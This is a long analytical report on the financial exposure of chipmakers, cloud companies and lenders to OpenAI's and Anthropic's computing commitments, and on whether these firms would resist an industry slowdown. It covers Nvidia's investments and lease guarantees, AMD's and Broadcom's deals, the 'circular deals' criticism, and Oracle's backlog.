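# Suppliers and financiers with a stake in continued AI scaling

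## How frontier labs, their suppliers and their financiers are connected

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies improve their models partly by scaling, which means using more computing power and spending more money to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud companies buy chips, put up buildings, contract for electricity and borrow part of the cost. In this report, "supplier" means any firm that sells, houses, powers or finances computing for frontier labs.

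The labs have promised their suppliers a great deal of future business. A supplier's exposure is the money it would lose if the labs bought less than expected. This exposure became more than an accounting matter in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts his statement and Sam Altman of OpenAI's agreement with it. A slowdown is any decision that makes frontier AI advance more slowly than it otherwise would. Whether the suppliers would resist one, and whether they would do so together, is an open question.

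### What a lab pays for

AI labs use computing for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time someone asks it something. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialized processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Customers pay for inference, so a lab that stopped providing it would lose almost all its business. A lab could stop training and still earn money, at least until its customers switched to a rival's newer model.

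The industry measures computing sites by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

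That money comes from customers or investors, and the mix differs by lab. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). People familiar with its finances expect it to burn another $45 billion of cash in 2026 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). OpenAI therefore pays its suppliers partly with investors' money, and some of those investors are also its suppliers. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received close to half of the $34 billion, Cape Fear Advisors estimates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

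### Where one dollar goes

Money from a lab's computing budget usually goes first to a cloud company. The lab is reserving processors, networking and storage rather than buying a building, as Axios explained in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), and it typically reserves them for years.

The contracts that headlines report as billions "committed" vary a lot in how firmly they bind the labs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. These include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the machines, though it can still get out if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. OpenAI has published no such terms for most of its deals. Anthropic's agreement to rent computing from SpaceX for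 $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 is looser. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

The cloud company cannot book the dollar as revenue until it delivers the computing. Until then the dollar is part of its backlog, the revenue under signed contracts that it has not yet earned. American accounts list this as remaining performance obligations. The backlog of the big cloud companies had passed $2.3 trillion by August 2026, according to CFi.CN's *云积压订单飙至2.3万亿 科技巨头AI投资获强支撑* (2026), though that total also includes contracts with many ordinary corporate customers. Much of the revenue is far off. Oracle expected to earn only 12% of its backlog within a year, and Microsoft 30%. The backlog is also not a debt that the labs already owe. OpenAI's costs arise in batches as each site starts up, according to analysts at the brokerage Bernstein,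 whose estimates 杨 (2026) reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. They expect its annual bill to peak in 2031 if every contract runs to plan.

The cloud company has to spend long before it collects revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a frontier data center needs about $44 billion in capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) for each gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion, or about 68%, buys computing hardware, and $14 billion covers everything else.

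Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed the chips in most of those machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and in January 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on more capacity. Bernstein estimates that chip factories like TSMC's, memory makers and the makers of chip-factory equipment each get only 3 to 4 cents of every dollar spent on a data center, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines take about 6 cents, transformers 5, backup power 4 and cooling 4.

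Electricity is a small part of a data center's annual cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American data center costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase of servers and buildings spread over their useful lives. Its assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and similar needs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. The lifespan of the computing equipment affects the total far more. The site costs about $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. These figures are averages for a site that runs entirely on grid power, and they exclude the cloud company's profit. They explain why a chipmaker and a power company can depend on the same data center to very different degrees.

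Lenders also have a stake in continued AI scaling. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the best worked example, tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's own build-out.

Investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this transaction. That company buys racks of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom, a chip company that profits from every TPU system sold, has promised to cover much of the remaining loss.

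Five sets of developers borrowed about $15.2 billion for the buildings. They will rent the finished space to Fluidstack, a company whose main business is renting out AI computing, and Fluidstack will pass it on to Anthropic. Google has promised the lenders partial cover if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

Anthropic's rent can therefore end up with an insurer or a private-credit fund, which lends investors' money outside the banks and the public bond markets. The same arrangement sets out who bears the loss if Anthropic doesn't pay, and two of those firms sell the equipment. When Anthropic announced this $50 billion program in November 2025, its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the labs in the near future. That seems right for 2026, but it depends on suppliers with strong balance sheets being willing to back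 their own customers financially.

### From 2019 to late 2026

The pattern of cloud companies investing in AI labs that are also their customers began with a relatively small deal. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in the year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion, while Anthropic became a large user of both companies' clouds and chips.

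In 2025 the labs' purchase contracts grew larger than their suppliers' investments in them. OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle and, as part of a corporate restructuring in October, $250 billion from Microsoft. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on November 18 Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion combined in Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Azure. Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment helps pay for its own sales, though Anthropic's commitment to Azure was several times Microsoft's investment.

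The sums grew again in 2026. OpenAI told investors in February to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion, then gave a figure of $856 billion in its July presentation (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). In November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing and some running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion is due within a year.

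On the other side of these contracts, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), who tracks this spending in *Follow the CAPEX*, expects the four to reach a trillion dollars in 2027, barring serious "pacing" of the AI market. Their free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, had dropped by 70% in a year. US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

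AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing, at face value and with optional amounts included, and attributes 89% of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share of actual use is much lower. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs probably ran on 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The figures are compatible because Google and Meta mostly own their chips and need no contract to use them, and because the contracts are for capacity that mostly does not exist yet. Suppliers therefore depend more heavily on the two labs for the capacity they have promised to build than for the capacity they had already built, which had a broad set of customers.

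### Four kinds of slowdown

People who talk about "slowing down AI" can mean quite different things:

- A lab pause: one lab stops training or delays a release. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026.
- An agreed limit: several labs agree on how fast capability may grow. Anthropic wants pacing to work this way and will not do it alone, on the reading of its prospectus in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
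- A legal cap on computing: a law limits training computation or chips. A statute might, for instance, forbid any training run above a fixed number of calculations.
- A restriction on building: a government blocks or delays new data centers. A mild case is in Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears*, where local officials in Michigan refused to fast-track a site that Oracle planned for OpenAI.

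A pause in training and a freeze on new sites interrupt the flow of money at different points. A lab that pauses training still serves its users and owes its minimum payments. Under a freeze on new sites, every lab can still train on the machines it already has, and builders are the first to lose work.

### A shared interest and joint action

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. They say this capital "bets on speed" and conclude that "it will not let the companies slow down either."

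Frontier labs, their suppliers and their financiers may turn out to be a bloc, meaning a group of firms that share an interest and act together to defend it. Every landlord in a city gains from high rents, but it doesn't follow that the landlords meet to fix them. Similarly, the financial evidence shows that these firms share an interest. Showing that they also act together requires separate evidence.

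There are reasons to doubt it from the start. The suppliers are rivals. Anthropic warns its future shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could keep scarce computing for their own products, so a pause at Anthropic might suit one of them nicely. Their stakes also carry less power than the dollar amounts suggest: the non-voting class of shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". And financiers sometimes do the slowing themselves. The investment firm Blue Owl walked away from talks about that same Michigan site, partly because it feared delays and disliked the terms. (Oracle said its financing talks were on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl.)

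The suppliers and financiers could still act as a bloc. Rivals in many industries lobby together, and a shareholder without votes can still influence a lab if it is the only company with enough chips to rent out. Contracts and accounts can show how much each supplier stands to lose, but finding out whether suppliers act together requires looking at what they have lobbied for and how they behaved when a lab paused.

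## Chipmakers: sales, ownership stakes and guarantees

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI processors, and most of its chips reach the frontier labs through cloud companies and server makers. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and agreed to cover part of OpenAI's rent if OpenAI stops paying. Nvidia would lose money on all of these if the labs cut their spending, but some losses would come much sooner than others.

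### Sales and unpaid bills

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of that, or 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Everything else Nvidia sells, from gaming cards to car computers, brought in $8.2 billion, too little to replace its data center sales.

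Nvidia splits its data-center sales into "hyperscale", meaning the biggest cloud and internet companies, and everyone else. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports hyperscale sales of $60.1 billion. Sales to the rest, which include smaller AI clouds, industry and ordinary businesses, almost tripled in a year to $47.5 billion.

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the quarter to July 26, 2026, is the best source on individual buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the company's fiscal year. Nvidia does not name them, and some may be manufacturers that assemble servers for other companies. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where many of those manufacturers are based, made 28% of purchases in the July quarter. The accounts therefore don't show the AI labs' share of sales. Epoch AI's estimate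 that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power gives a rough idea, but it also counts Google's and Amazon's chips, on which Anthropic relies heavily.

Customers also owe Nvidia for chips it has already delivered. This debt grew from $38.5 billion in January 2026 to $63.1 billion in July, when five direct customers owed 70% of it. By October it had reached $81 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), partly because Nvidia had given reliable customers longer to pay. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but some customers with investment-grade credit ratings get between 90 days and a year.

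This already affects Nvidia's cash. It earned $59.7 billion in the July quarter, but its operations brought in only $24.1 billion of cash. The largest reason for the gap was a $22.3 billion rise in unpaid customer bills. The customers with the longest payment terms have strong credit and would probably pay for what they have even if the labs slowed down, so the bigger danger for Nvidia is that they would not order more.

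### What Nvidia owes its own suppliers

Chips take months to make and chip factories take years to build, so Nvidia orders far ahead. Its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Insider attributes the latest rise mainly to long-term contracts for memory. Other promises to suppliers and customers bring the total to $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

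About $267 billion of Nvidia's July commitments falls due by January 2029, or about $27 billion a quarter. Its cost of sales in the July quarter was $24 billion. If the $390 billion follows a similar timetable, Nvidia will have to take about $41 billion of supplies a quarter. Its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 implies costs of roughly $37 billion. On these numbers, Nvidia needs sales to stay at about their late-2026 level for two more years to use what it has ordered, but it doesn't need the boom to continue.

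Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its agreements with suppliers before it places firm orders, occasionally at a cost. It still took charges when the US government began in April 2025 to require a license for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia (2026) lists $4.5 billion of H20 charges for that quarter, mostly for stock and supplies it could no longer use. Those charges were for one product in one country, at a time when Nvidia's forward orders were a small fraction of today's.

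Many of these contracts are with memory makers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Memory is a cyclical business, and SK Hynix ran an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when demand for phones and PCs slumped. Demand from AI then revived the industry, and in December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to keep up with orders from data centers.

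Long-term contracts shift some of the memory makers' risk to Nvidia, which has promised to buy whether or not the labs still want the chips. But most of these commitments end around the start of 2029, and a memory factory lasts much longer. For now, the contracts seem to favor the memory makers. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia forecasts a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of 71 to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, down from almost 75%. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following year.

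Nvidia also helps pay for its suppliers' expansion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six companies that test and package chips or make their substrates (the boards chips sit on) and optical parts. In November Nvidia added two more substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. The new capacity arrives in 2027 and 2028. A small substrate maker that doubles its factories for one customer may well depend more on continued scaling than Nvidia does.

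### Shares in customers, and profit from them

Nvidia valued its shares in other companies at about $99 billion in July 2026, up from $40 billion in January. That was almost a third of its total assets. It could not quickly sell much of this because $36.9 billion of its listed shares had short-term sale restrictions and about half of the total was in private companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among those private companies. The notes to Nvidia's accounts give only a total, but the announcements give a clearer idea of what each stake costs. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI. In July it still had $25 billion of investments to make in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private firms, subject to conditions. In October it put $3 billion into a share offering by Meta,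 which agreed at the same time to use more Nvidia equipment, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026).

These stakes feed into Nvidia's profit in a way that can mislead. Nvidia records private shares at what it paid for them until there is evidence of a new price, such as a funding round in which somebody else pays more. At that point it adds the difference to its profit. No cash arrives and Nvidia has not sold a single extra chip. The adjusted profit that Nvidia publishes strips out these gains, along with much smaller items such as acquisition costs, so a simple subtraction shows roughly how much they contributed after tax:

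| Quarter ending in 2026 | Reported profit | Adjusted profit | Difference | Share of reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $58.3 billion | $45.5 billion | $12.8 billion | 22% |
| July | $59.7 billion | $54.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 10% |
| October | $65.3 billion | about $64.8 billion | about $0.5 billion | under 1% |

The October adjusted figure is an estimate from Nvidia's earnings per share, which were $2.70 reported and $2.68 adjusted.

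Gains on the shares it held made up a large part of Nvidia's profit in the spring but very little of it by the fall. Profit from sales grew by about a fifth each quarter. If the labs' valuations fell, Nvidia would have to write down its holdings and could report a very poor quarter. But if it kept selling chips at the October rate, it could lose its entire $40 billion of announced investment in OpenAI and Anthropic and still have a profitable quarter. Nvidia would struggle to sustain that rate in a slowdown severe enough to ruin both labs.

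### The OpenAI investment plan

Vendor financing means a seller invests in, lends to or guarantees the debts of its own customers. Carmakers do it when they lend buyers the price of a car. Nvidia and OpenAI announced a much larger version in September 2025. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into service.

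Divided evenly, that is $10 billion for each gigawatt. The money for one of them would have moved roughly like this:

1. OpenAI, or a cloud company acting for it, orders about $30 billion of hardware, on Epoch AI's estimate.
2. Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares from OpenAI.
3. OpenAI finds the other $20 billion from its customers, from other investors or from lenders. If a cloud company bought the machines, OpenAI pays for them over several years as rent.
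4. Nvidia delivers the hardware and books the sale. If all of it came from Nvidia at the usual 75% gross margin, Nvidia would make about $22 billion before research and other running costs.

Nvidia would net about $12 billion even if its new OpenAI shares proved worthless. Its high margins make this kind of deal attractive.

The $20 billion in the third step is evidence of real demand, because it has to come from people who have no chips to sell and who think the computing, or at least a share of OpenAI, is worth the price. The other $10 billion is weaker evidence, because Nvidia would be paying for a third of its own sale. The machines would be built and used either way, but no one could tell from the sales figures how many OpenAI would have ordered without Nvidia's help.

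If OpenAI then decided it needed fewer gigawatts, Nvidia would lose up to $30 billion of sales for each one dropped. It would also keep the $10 billion it had planned to invest, which would limit the damage. But the OpenAI shares it had already bought would probably lose value, since investors had priced them expecting OpenAI to keep growing.

Nvidia and OpenAI never turned their $100 billion plan into a binding contract. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of shares in an OpenAI funding round, alongside Amazon and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the following month that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion because OpenAI was preparing to go public. Under the new deal, Nvidia's payments were no longer tied to each gigawatt that OpenAI installed, so they would not automatically slow if installation slowed.

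### OpenAI's rent in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia also guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building the campus, and an OpenAI affiliate is to lease space there for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia gave the guarantee because OpenAI loses money and does not yet have a credit rating good enough to reassure lenders and landlords, who want to know that the tenant will still be paying in twenty years.

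Nvidia has effectively lent OpenAI its credit rating, and in exchange the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. On Epoch AI's figures, 4.25 gigawatts of capacity would hold roughly $128 billion of computing hardware, and that hardware will need replacing more than once during a 20-year lease. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

The $105 billion equals about five months of Nvidia's profit at the October rate and is nearly twice the $57 billion that Nvidia held in cash and marketable debt securities in July. But the guarantee covers payments that fall due over many years, so Nvidia would not have to pay it all at once. If the payments were spread evenly over twenty years, they would average about $5 billion a year, or roughly one week's profit.

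That comparison understates Nvidia's risk. OpenAI would most likely default because the AI business had gone badly, which would also have shrunk Nvidia's profit. Bankers call this wrong-way risk: the guarantor is weakest when someone needs the guarantee. Nvidia would also be paying for a building full of chips, and if it tried to resell them, it would be competing with many other sellers.

How much Nvidia would owe in a slowdown depends on when it happens. Each guarantee takes effect only when its lease begins, and the amount rises as SB Energy completes nine phases of construction. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. If a government froze new construction in 2027, Nvidia would lose the sales but owe nothing under the guarantee. It could owe a great deal if OpenAI failed in 2032, with the campus complete. The guarantee ends if OpenAI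 earns a satisfactory credit rating, and otherwise declines over each lease.

The guarantee gives Nvidia a reason to care about OpenAI's solvency, separate from its interest in how fast OpenAI scales. If OpenAI paused training but could still pay its rent, Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantee. Nvidia might prefer a cautious OpenAI with steady customers to a reckless one that ran out of money, though it would surely prefer a fast-scaling one with steady customers to either.

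### Support for specialist AI clouds

Specialist AI clouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, whose heavy borrowing makes it especially sensitive to lost income. Nvidia backs these companies in several ways, each of which makes it easier for them to buy Nvidia's products.

Nvidia guarantees the data center leases of some cloud companies, up to $3.5 billion in total. The companies have set aside $712 million to cover part of that. Nvidia's exposure falls as they pay their landlords over five to seven years, and it is small compared with the Ohio guarantee.

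Nvidia has committed a larger sum, $36 billion, to what it calls AI cloud agreements. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing on it. If another customer will pay more, the cloud company can sell the capacity to that customer instead, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. In some cases Nvidia then gets a share of the revenue. CoreWeave disclosed an early example in September 2025, an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion under which Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell through April 2032.

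This costs Nvidia very little when demand is strong, since customers compete for the machines. When demand falls, the cloud company has no other buyers, and Nvidia ends up renting back chips it sold a few years before. The agreement is like an insurance policy that Nvidia sells against weak demand for AI computing. Nvidia is perhaps poorly suited to offer one, because weak demand would hurt its main business too, but it does so because the agreement helps it sell chips now.

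Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data-center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies, but it will be the tenant if no one wants the space by the time the leases start. The leases start between its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years and run for about fifteen years.

Nvidia clearly wants outside investors to finance more of the AI infrastructure buildout. In August 2026 it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise over $500 billion from such investors, though the firms had yet to sign definitive agreements. Nvidia already had $3.3 billion of investments in firms that finance AI infrastructure. The most it could lose on the riskier of those investments was $4.7 billion, including money it had promised but not yet paid.

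### AMD and Broadcom

AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in general-purpose AI chips, made almost the opposite deal with OpenAI, offering it AMD shares instead of investing in it. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI is to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or roughly a tenth of the company for $1.6 million.

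OpenAI earns the AMD shares in batches. The first batch depends on the first gigawatt, and later ones depend on further purchases, technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price, which must reach $600 for the last batch. At that price all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, six gigawatts of hardware would cost about $180 billion, so the shares could cover more than half the cost.

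AMD's existing shareholders each end up owning a smaller part of the company, but only if the deal with OpenAI works. If OpenAI buys less than it planned, AMD loses the sales but keeps the shares that OpenAI has not earned. AMD has no stake in OpenAI to write down and no rent to cover. American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so their value also reduces the revenue that AMD reports. AMD offered Meta a similar deal in February 2026.

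A slowdown at OpenAI would therefore affect the two chipmakers differently. AMD would lose the future growth it hopes for, while Nvidia would lose sales and some of the value of its shares, and might later have to make payments. The AMD deal also gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying, because it forgoes money with every batch of AMD shares it fails to earn. OpenAI is also rewarded if AMD's share price rises, so it benefits when investors are enthusiastic about AI chips. Of the deals here, this is the clearest case of a supplier paying a lab to keep scaling.

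Broadcom helps companies design their own chips. It works with Google on the TPU, and in October 2025 it agreed to develop and install 10 gigawatts of custom chips with OpenAI by the end of 2029. AI chips brought in about $20 billion of its $64 billion revenue in the fiscal year to early November 2025. Unlike Nvidia, Broadcom also has a large software business to cushion a fall in AI sales. But its AI income comes from only a few customers, and a chip designed for one customer is hard to sell to another. Like Nvidia, Broadcom also underwrites a lab, by backing Anthropic's TPU leases.

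### The "circular deals" criticism

Critics who call these deals circular say the resulting sales are poor evidence of demand. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron, asked in 2025 why sellers would keep subsidizing buyers if demand for computing were unlimited. Others recalled Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent heavily to young telecom companies in the late 1990s. When those companies failed, Lucent lost the loans and the customers.

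Nvidia replied in a November 2025 memo to financial analysts that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere and earned most of their income from outside customers. It also denied relying on vendor financing to grow, and noted that its customers took an average of 53 days to pay. In August 2026, Huang added that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, whereas several frontier labs and many start-ups were now growing at once.

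Nvidia's point about size was sound when the company made it, but it is much weaker now. In the six months to July 2025, Nvidia spent $1.2 billion on shares in other companies, just over 1% of its revenue. In the same months of 2026 it spent $42.4 billion, or 24%. Customers' unpaid bills have also risen gradually, to about 64 days of sales by October. Still, even if all $42.4 billion had gone to customers and come straight back as orders, which is certainly an exaggeration, about three-quarters of Nvidia's sales would have been funded from other sources.

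The Ohio guarantee makes Nvidia's claim about outside capital harder to accept at face value. A lender who finances a data center because Nvidia backs the tenant is an outside investor, but the loan is not independent evidence that the tenant's business is sound. The 24% also excludes these guarantees, because they are not part of Nvidia's spending on shares.

The criticism also fits some of the chipmakers' customers better than others. By mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue from customers covered its computing bill, while OpenAI, which has received most of Nvidia's financing for AI labs, still relied on investors' money. On this evidence, the AI boom as a whole reflects real demand rather than demand created by suppliers' money, but the pace of OpenAI's expansion probably does depend on suppliers' willingness to fund it.

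The US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining Nvidia's accounting practices, according to press accounts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Reporters had not established whether it concerns Nvidia's deals with its customers.

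## Large cloud companies: Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold the largest contracts to rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two labs make up close to half of the backlog at all four companies, so the four look about equally exposed based on their contracts alone. They differ much more in their other earnings and in how they pay for construction.

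| | Oracle | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | $664 billion (August 2026) | $677 billion (September 2026) | $364 billion (March 2026), plus over $100 billion from Anthropic in April | over $460 billion (March 2026) |
| Labs' share of backlog | OpenAI: about 45% | OpenAI: about 45% (January 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic: about half | Anthropic: over 40% |
| Stakes in labs | none disclosed | about 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion in Anthropic | up to $33 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI | about 14% of Anthropic (early 2025); up to $40 billion more since |
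| Capital spending per year | $90–95 billion (forecast, year to May 2027) | about $158 billion (September quarter's rate) | about $200 billion (February forecast for 2026) | $175–185 billion (February forecast for 2026) |
| Debt, excluding leases | $125 billion (August 2026) | $43 billion (June 2025) | $66 billion (December 2025) | $47 billion (December 2025) |
| Revenue from other business per year | $49 billion outside cloud infrastructure (year to May 2026) | about $329 billion from customers other than OpenAI (September quarter's rate) | $588 billion outside its cloud (2025) | $344 billion outside its cloud (2025) |
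| Net profit per year | $17 billion (year to May 2026) | about $147 billion (September quarter's rate) | $78 billion (2025) | $132 billion (2025) |

The backlog figures for Oracle and Microsoft come from their autumn results, Oracle (2026) and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Amazon's and Google's backlogs have almost certainly grown since March.

Microsoft published its own figure for OpenAI's share in January 2026, but the other companies' shares are estimates. The estimate for Amazon combines OpenAI's contracts, worth $138 billion, with Anthropic's, worth just over $100 billion. The estimate for Google is based on press reports that Anthropic had promised it about $200 billion over five years, and the estimate for Oracle is based on a contract that journalists reported in September 2025.

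### Oracle and its $300 billion contract

Oracle became known for selling databases, and it still gets most of its revenue from software and services. Its contract with OpenAI is worth a reported $300 billion over about five years, or $60 billion a year on average. Oracle (2026) reports revenue of $67.4 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026, of which $18.1 billion came from renting out cloud infrastructure. In an average year of the contract, OpenAI alone would pay Oracle more than three times what all its infrastructure customers paid in fiscal 2026.

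Oracle has received very little of this money. No customer accounted for 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a digest of Oracle's annual report. OpenAI therefore paid Oracle less than $6.7 billion that year, and its payments would have to grow about ninefold to reach the contract's annual average.

Estimates of OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog range from 45% to 57%, mostly because the backlog keeps growing. Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk* used the December 2025 backlog of $523 billion to conclude that OpenAI made up more than half. The $300 billion deal was 54% of the $553 billion backlog that Oracle reported in March 2026, 47% of June's $638 billion and 45% of August's $664 billion. All these percentages assume that the whole $300 billion is still in the backlog and that OpenAI has signed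 nothing else with Oracle. Oracle could resolve the uncertainty by publishing OpenAI's share, as Microsoft did.

OpenAI can't yet afford the contract out of its own sales. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October 2026, according to *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026). That is less than the contract's average of $60 billion a year, and OpenAI has other cloud companies to pay too. Oracle is counting on OpenAI to grow a lot or keep finding investors. A slowdown could therefore hurt Oracle even if it only stopped OpenAI from growing.

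Oracle expects 13% of its backlog, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year. It expects about half to do so within three years, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, an account of its September earnings call. That implies about $123 billion a year in the second and third years, well above the roughly $90 billion in total revenue that Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2027.

Oracle spent $55.7 billion on construction and equipment in fiscal 2026 and expects to spend $90–95 billion in fiscal 2027. This spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and by another $5.4 billion in the quarter to August. It covered the gap by raising $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shareholders in fiscal 2026, then sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer.

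Some of Oracle's customers have begun to share this cost, either by paying in advance for the chips or by buying the chips themselves for Oracle to run. Such arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware by June. The customer is lending to the seller, the reverse of Nvidia's vendor financing. Oracle received $11.4 billion in these advance payments in the August quarter, without which its cash shortfall would have been $16.8 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

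However, these terms mostly apply to contracts that Oracle signed in 2026. The OpenAI contract is older, and Oracle has probably had to finance much more of it. In December 2025, Oracle disclosed that it had signed $248 billion of leases that had yet to begin, nearly all for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract lasts about five years, and if OpenAI doesn't renew it, Oracle will owe rent on the buildings for another decade or more.

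### What a smaller OpenAI would cost Oracle

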